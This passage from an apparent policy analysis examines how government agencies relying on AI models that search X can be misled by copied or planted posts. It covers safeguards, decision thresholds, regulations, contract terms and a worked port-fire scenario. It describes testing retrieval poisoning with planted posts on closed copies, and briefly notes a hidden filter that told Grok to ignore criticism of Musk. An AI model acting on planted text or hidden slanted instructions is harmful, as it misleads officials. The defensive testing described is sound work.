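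This can happen even if no official posts anything. If the navy sends patrol boats, people on the quay will film them, and the assistant may report a military response to a drone attack. These witnesses are honest and did not copy harbourlight_77, so checking who first uploaded each video would not expose the problem. Somebody would also have to know why the navy sent the boats, and that may be secret, whereas a machine citation loop like Grokipedia's can leave a link to follow.

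### When agencies ask the same system

Three agencies might each ask an assistant about the depot, write their own assessments and then meet to compare them. If all three blame a drone, the agreement will look like corroboration.

Suppose an answer to a yes-or-no question is right 80% of the time. If three systems make independent errors, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time. When they agree, the shared answer is right with probability

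0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 98%.

If all three agencies use one system that gives everyone the same answer, their agreement leaves the probability at 80%.

Grok's searches vary, so the three agencies could get different wording and links, which would make their agreement look more independent than it was. Using different vendors would help only partly, since two models that search X can both find the same clip.

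*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini dominate use among public-sector workers, mostly because individuals rather than employers adopted them. Two offices may therefore rely on the same assistant without either knowing it. The survey recruited participants online and may overrepresent people who are comfortable with digital tools.

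Nobody seems to have measured how often either kind of false confirmation happens in government. In the depot case, the three agencies could discover their false confirmation by comparing the posts behind their answers, if each had saved them.

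## Which safeguards lower the risk

Keeping copies of the posts behind each answer is cheap, and several other safeguards depend on it.

### Keeping, tracing and grading posts

A useful record holds the official's question, the searches the assistant ran, the posts in the order the model received them, the time and the model version. An analyst can then check an answer even after the search results have changed. The text of 44 posts might take up 100 kilobytes, so a million answers would fit on a laptop. Video needs far more space, so an agency might save clips only when somebody acts on the answer. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, because the archive would hold posts that frightened witnesses had since deleted, and a leak could expose those witnesses.

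An agency that saves posts can also count their original sources instead of the posts themselves. Software that compares video frames could group the 41 posts of the depot clip into one entry within seconds, leaving four entries in total: the clip, two reports of a pump explosion and the old footage. The software should group posts rather than delete them, because a wrong deletion can lose the only eyewitness account, while a wrong grouping takes someone only a few minutes to sort out. The software will miss some reworded copies, and a person would still have to trace the clip to a private chat group and might not succeed.

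Each entry can then have a source grade, and the answer can have a two-sentence summary of what it is based on. These show the reader doubts that a smooth paragraph leaves out. The evidence for grades is weaker than the evidence for tracing, since even trained officers applied grades inconsistently. A plain description such as "one anonymous account, opened in March" probably helps more people than "F3" does. If an analyst needs three minutes per entry, grading the four depot entries takes twelve minutes, which is fine for a morning briefing but too slow for an emergency. The analyst could then grade only the entry that matters most to the decision.

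### Treating the feed as a tip

None of this helps if the original clip is fake or the whole channel is misleading. The best protection then is to treat the feed as a reason to investigate and to require confirmation from a different kind of source before acting. For example, one call to the White House would have disproved the hacked Associated Press post.

People can die while officials wait for a second source, so the rule has to depend on the action. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a false report, *L* the loss from ignoring a true one, and *p* the probability that the report is true. Acting beats doing nothing if

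*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose moving the night crew off the quay for nothing does 1 unit of harm, and leaving them there during a real attack does 20. The threshold for moving them is 1/21, or about 5%, so the 18% that a single post justified for the drone claim is enough. Suppose also that striking back at the wrong party does 90 units of harm and failing to strike back does 10. The threshold for striking is then 90%, which is above the 85% ceiling in the earlier single-channel example, so no number of posts from that channel could justify the strike.

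The official could also wait ten minutes for a phone call. If the call would settle the matter, moving the crew immediately has an expected harm of 0.82 × 1, because there is an 82% chance that no drone struck. Waiting has an expected harm of 0.18 × *D*, where *D* is the extra harm that ten minutes would do in a real attack. Waiting is better only if *D* is below about 4.6 units. An agency can decide in advance which actions need a second source, because nobody will do this calculation at night during a fire.

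### Choosing a second source

A second feed can add false alarms as well as useful warnings. Suppose each of two feeds detects 80% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 5% of nights without an attack, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real attacks caught | Quiet nights with a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One feed reports it | 80% | 5% |
| Either of two feeds reports it | 96% | 9.75% |
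| Both feeds report it | 64% | 0.25% |

An agency that always waits for both feeds to agree misses a fifth of the attacks it would have caught with one. It makes more sense to let either feed trigger a check, and to require agreement only for actions where a mistake would be serious.

The bottom row also depends on the feeds failing separately, so an agency should choose a second source that is unlikely to fail in the same way as the first. Dataminr and Twitter, for example, were different companies, but Dataminr's alerts came from tweets, so a false claim on Twitter could have reached an analyst through both products.

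| Second source | What it protects against | When it can fail together with X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another social network | X's ranking, its prices and an outage | The same people post the same clip on both |
| A news agency | Anonymous posters' mistakes | Its reporter is quoting the clip |
| A heat-sensing satellite | Old or invented footage of a fire | Seldom, though cloud can hide a fire |
| A call to the depot's control room | Anything the staff can see for themselves | The staff have read the posts, or the fire has cut the line |

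Another social network is the easiest source to add, but it does the least to verify the drone claim. A phone call takes almost no effort if the agency has the right number, though someone has to keep the numbers for hundreds of sites up to date. Remote villages may have no control room to call and few satellite passes. There the feed may be all the agency has for hours, and until it has another source it can only treat the report as unconfirmed.

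### What three assistants can add

The Pentagon has chosen a different kind of variety by offering Grok and ChatGPT alongside Gemini on GenAI.mil. Lopez said users can get a "first, second and third opinion". An unnamed official told DefenseScoop that the department was building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

This argument is sound when the risk is losing a supplier, and the Pentagon itself provides the best example. It had planned to put Anthropic's Claude on the portal too, but the two sides fell out over Anthropic's insistence on limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. A federal judge called the designation "illegal and baseless" in August 2026, but an office that depended on Claude would have had to find a replacement before then.

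Using three vendors helps much less when the feed itself is misleading. Suppose the posts about a yes-or-no question point the wrong way 15% of the time, and each model independently misreads them 10% of the time. One model is right 78% of the time. The majority of three models reading the same posts is right 83% of the time, and adding more models can't raise that above 85%. The extra models help by correcting one another's misreadings, and one might notice that the clip shows no drone. But they can't learn more about the fire than the posts contain.

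A second model adds evidence about the event when it finds material with a separate origin. Gemini can search the web through Google, so it might find a notice on the fire service's own site. ChatGPT Mil searches offline content, which may include nothing about last night, so its answer could be a guess. If an official asks Gemini whether Grok's answer sounds right and Gemini runs no new search, it has little besides Grok's wording to judge by. A model's training may still help with older facts, such as who owns the depot.

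Officials can get more from the portal by asking each assistant the same neutral question before showing it another's answer, then comparing the original posts and pages behind the replies. This takes a few extra minutes. Disagreement between the assistants gives the official a reason to check further, but agreement isn't proof, since ChatGPT and Grok both placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv.

### Testing for drift and planted text

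The slow ranking change in the foreign-ministry example was hard to spot because the agency asked one question on one feed. It could ask the same twenty questions every Monday on X and a second network, and track the gap between the two. With 44 posts per question and feed, the gap for one question typically changes by about 15 percentage points from week to week by chance alone. Averaging over twenty questions reduces this chance variation to about 3.4 points, so a 12-point shift that affected all the subjects would stand out. Copied posts would make the figures noisier. At X Search's price, the X half would cost $4.40 a week, or about $230 a year, and reading the results would take someone about an hour.

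Running the X half in two ways would help. A fixed keyword search, repeated every week, shows whether the feed has changed. Asking Grok a question in ordinary language and letting it write the searches tests the feed and the assistant together. If the fixed search results stay the same while Grok's answers change, something in the assistant has probably changed. Neither method can show why people on X and people elsewhere have begun to disagree.

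Tests for planted text need more care, because posting false reports on X as a test would mislead the public. An agency can instead add planted posts to saved sets of posts on a closed copy of the system and compare the answers with and without them. The testers should vary the wording of the planted posts and keep the test question out of them, so that the posts aren't too easy to spot. They should also count answers that became vaguer.

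A closed test can't measure how often X's search would return a planted post. The agency could measure this by publishing harmless posts containing a made-up word, as researchers did to test Twitter's academic search, and seeing how often Grok retrieves them when asked about the word. The result would overestimate an attacker's success on a busy subject, where planted posts would compete with others. If 100 planted attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate all 100 would fail roughly 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

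These tests take weeks of skilled work. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, a campaign statement, argued that political favouritism was no substitute for independent testing. Branch, of Public Citizen, had earlier asked the White House budget office to publish any safety tests that informed the decision to buy Grok. An agency could publish the failure rates but withhold the planted texts, since full results could help attackers.

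### What current rules require

US rules cover the model in much more detail than the feed. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires agencies to ask every language-model vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary card on the model, system or data, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also request information on grounding, system prompts and source citations. Neither the required nor the optional items cover how a live feed ranks its posts or what it leaves out. The memo exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it there. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

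An earlier memo, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), may apply to the feed indirectly. It requires impact assessments for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An assessment must consider whether the data suits the purpose, and that data could include posts the system retrieves. But an official who reads an answer and then decides may not count as using high-impact AI, however much the answer influenced the decision. OMB's procurement guidance also asks agencies to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds a feature, and live search of X would be an obvious example.

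The General Services Administration (GSA) came closer to regulating retrieval, but its final contract clause was weaker than its drafts. The March 2026 draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required "complete source attribution" for retrieved material, with links and relevant excerpts. The June draft would have barred contractors from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model through "RAG references", among other methods, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. The final clause took effect on 19 October. It dropped the language on partisan judgments and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation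 Window* that contractors must still summarise retrieval sources, but only to the extent that the system records them.

The final clause gives agencies useful powers to run their own automated tests on the system as their staff use it and to suspend it at any time. Contractors must report a material change that degrades truthfulness within seven days of identifying it. But a ranking change on X could degrade truthfulness without anybody at the company connecting it to the answers the government receives, and then the seven-day period would never start. The clause is also mainly for new contracts, though contracting officers can add it to older ones, such as the September 2025 deal for Grok, and GSA planned to include it in a November update to its main schedule of standing contracts.

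ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* is the rule that applies most directly to intelligence agencies. Agencies must make reasonable efforts to find the original sources of the data they buy and learn how the seller generated and aggregated it. They must also assess its quality, including any underlying biases. The framework's definition of "access" covers viewing data under a licence without storing it, so a live search of a paid feed should count as access.

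A paid X feed would probably fall under the framework's stricter rules as well, because it contains many Americans' political opinions. Those rules direct agencies to consider whether a vendor might see or reuse their search terms, and senators asked a similar question about SpaceX. In urgent cases, agencies can gain access first and complete the assessment promptly afterwards. But a supply officer or a civilian department outside the intelligence community doesn't have to follow the framework.

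The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses some of these problems. Organisations that use a high-risk system must ensure that input data under their control is relevant and sufficiently representative, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months if they control them. The system's design must help the people overseeing it stay aware of automation bias. The input data requirement largely doesn't cover a private feed that the user can't control. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security, and a general assistant that answers questions about events would often not be high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

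### Terms for a contract

Since the rules mostly stop at the model, an agency that wants protection from a misleading feed has to put it in the contract. These terms follow from the failures above:

| Possible term | Failure it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| Thirty days' notice of planned changes to search ranking, moderation or the assistant's instructions, and same-day notice of emergency ones | Drift and sudden changes by the owner |
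| The full instructions and source filters in use, with a dated history | Hidden filters, such as the one that told Grok to ignore criticism of Musk |
| A log of each search, the posts it returned and their order | Answers that nobody can trace |
| Permission to keep those posts for at least a year, even if their authors delete them | Lost evidence |
| Access for the agency and outside auditors to run fixed searches and test planted posts on a closed copy | Drift and retrieval poisoning |
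| Ninety days' notice before a price rise or loss of access, with service continuing until then | Sudden loss of supply |

Some of these safeguards have precedents. According to Letson and colleagues, the June draft required thirty days' notice of planned material changes. The final clause calls for contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer a successor model alongside the old one for thirty days, or fifteen for a minor version. GSA's March draft also barred contractors from using the government's prompts to guide their own business decisions, which would matter to an agency asking Grok about a SpaceX competitor.

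The contract should explicitly give the agency the right to keep retrieved posts. Under the clause, the government owns its inputs and outputs, but the final definition of outputs excludes other companies' proprietary data and the contractor's "Background Data", which includes knowledge bases, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A vendor could argue that retrieved posts belong in one of those categories. The clause also requires contractors to delete government data, including indexes and caches, when a contract ends, so the agency should export its records first.

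The company would reasonably object that a social network adjusts its ranking constantly, and that notice of every adjustment would bury the few that matter. The contract could instead require notice only when a planned change would shift the results of the agency's standing questions by more than, say, five points. That also avoids asking for source code, which the June draft let contractors withhold as a trade secret.

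This commitment is harder to get when an agency buys Grok through a reseller. Zava points out that under GSA's clause, a contractor whose supplier retires a model only has to report it within five business days and try to get access to the successor. A reseller controls neither Grok's retirement date nor X's ranking, so the agency needs the commitment from the company that owns both Grok and X, and may have to pay for it. Grok costs each agency only 42 cents, so threatening to withhold payment would have no effect. The government's power to suspend Grok probably gives it more leverage.

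### An urgent report, from alert to decision

Suppose the duty officer of a national port agency receives the assistant's alert about the depot at 02:30. The agency has already written down which actions staff may take on an unconfirmed report, who can approve other actions and whom to call at each site.

1. At 02:30 the system saves the 44 posts and the searches that found them. It shows the officer four entries, not 44, and notes that the clip shows a fire but no drone.
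2. At 02:31 the officer splits the report into two claims: the depot is on fire, and a drone caused it. She marks both as unconfirmed.
3. At 02:32 she alerts the fire service, has the night crew leave the quay and tells a fuel barge moored there to move off. A needless move would cost little, and burning fuel is dangerous whatever set it alight.
4. At 02:33 she calls the depot's control room while a colleague calls the coastguard. They ask "What can you see from where you are?" before mentioning a drone, then ask whether the person has seen the posts.
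5. By 02:40 the control room hasn't answered, which could mean an attack, a power cut or an evacuation. The coastguard has flames on its own camera, which confirms the fire. It saw no drone on radar, but small drones are easy to miss, so this lowers the odds only slightly.
6. At 02:45 the satellite detection arrives. It supports only the claim about the fire.
7. At 02:50 she decides. She closes the port's north side and asks the air-defence unit to raise its watch, because both steps are easy to reverse. She does not recommend retaliation or name an attacker. Her message to the minister reads: "Fire confirmed by coastguard camera and satellite. Drone claim rests on one anonymous account. Two posts blame a pump. Depot staff not yet reached."
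8. The public notice reads "North quay closed because of a fire. Cause unknown." If the assistant finds this notice on its next search, it won't mistake it for confirmation of a drone strike.
9. She sets a review for 03:20 and lists what would change the decision: drone fragments, footage from a second camera, or a first-hand account from the depot. If a second alert reports another explosion before then, she reviews immediately.

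The crew starts moving two minutes after the alert, and deciding who is to blame can take as long as necessary. If nobody had answered the phone and cloud had hidden the fire, she would still have moved the crew, but the message to the minister would have described the fire as unconfirmed too.
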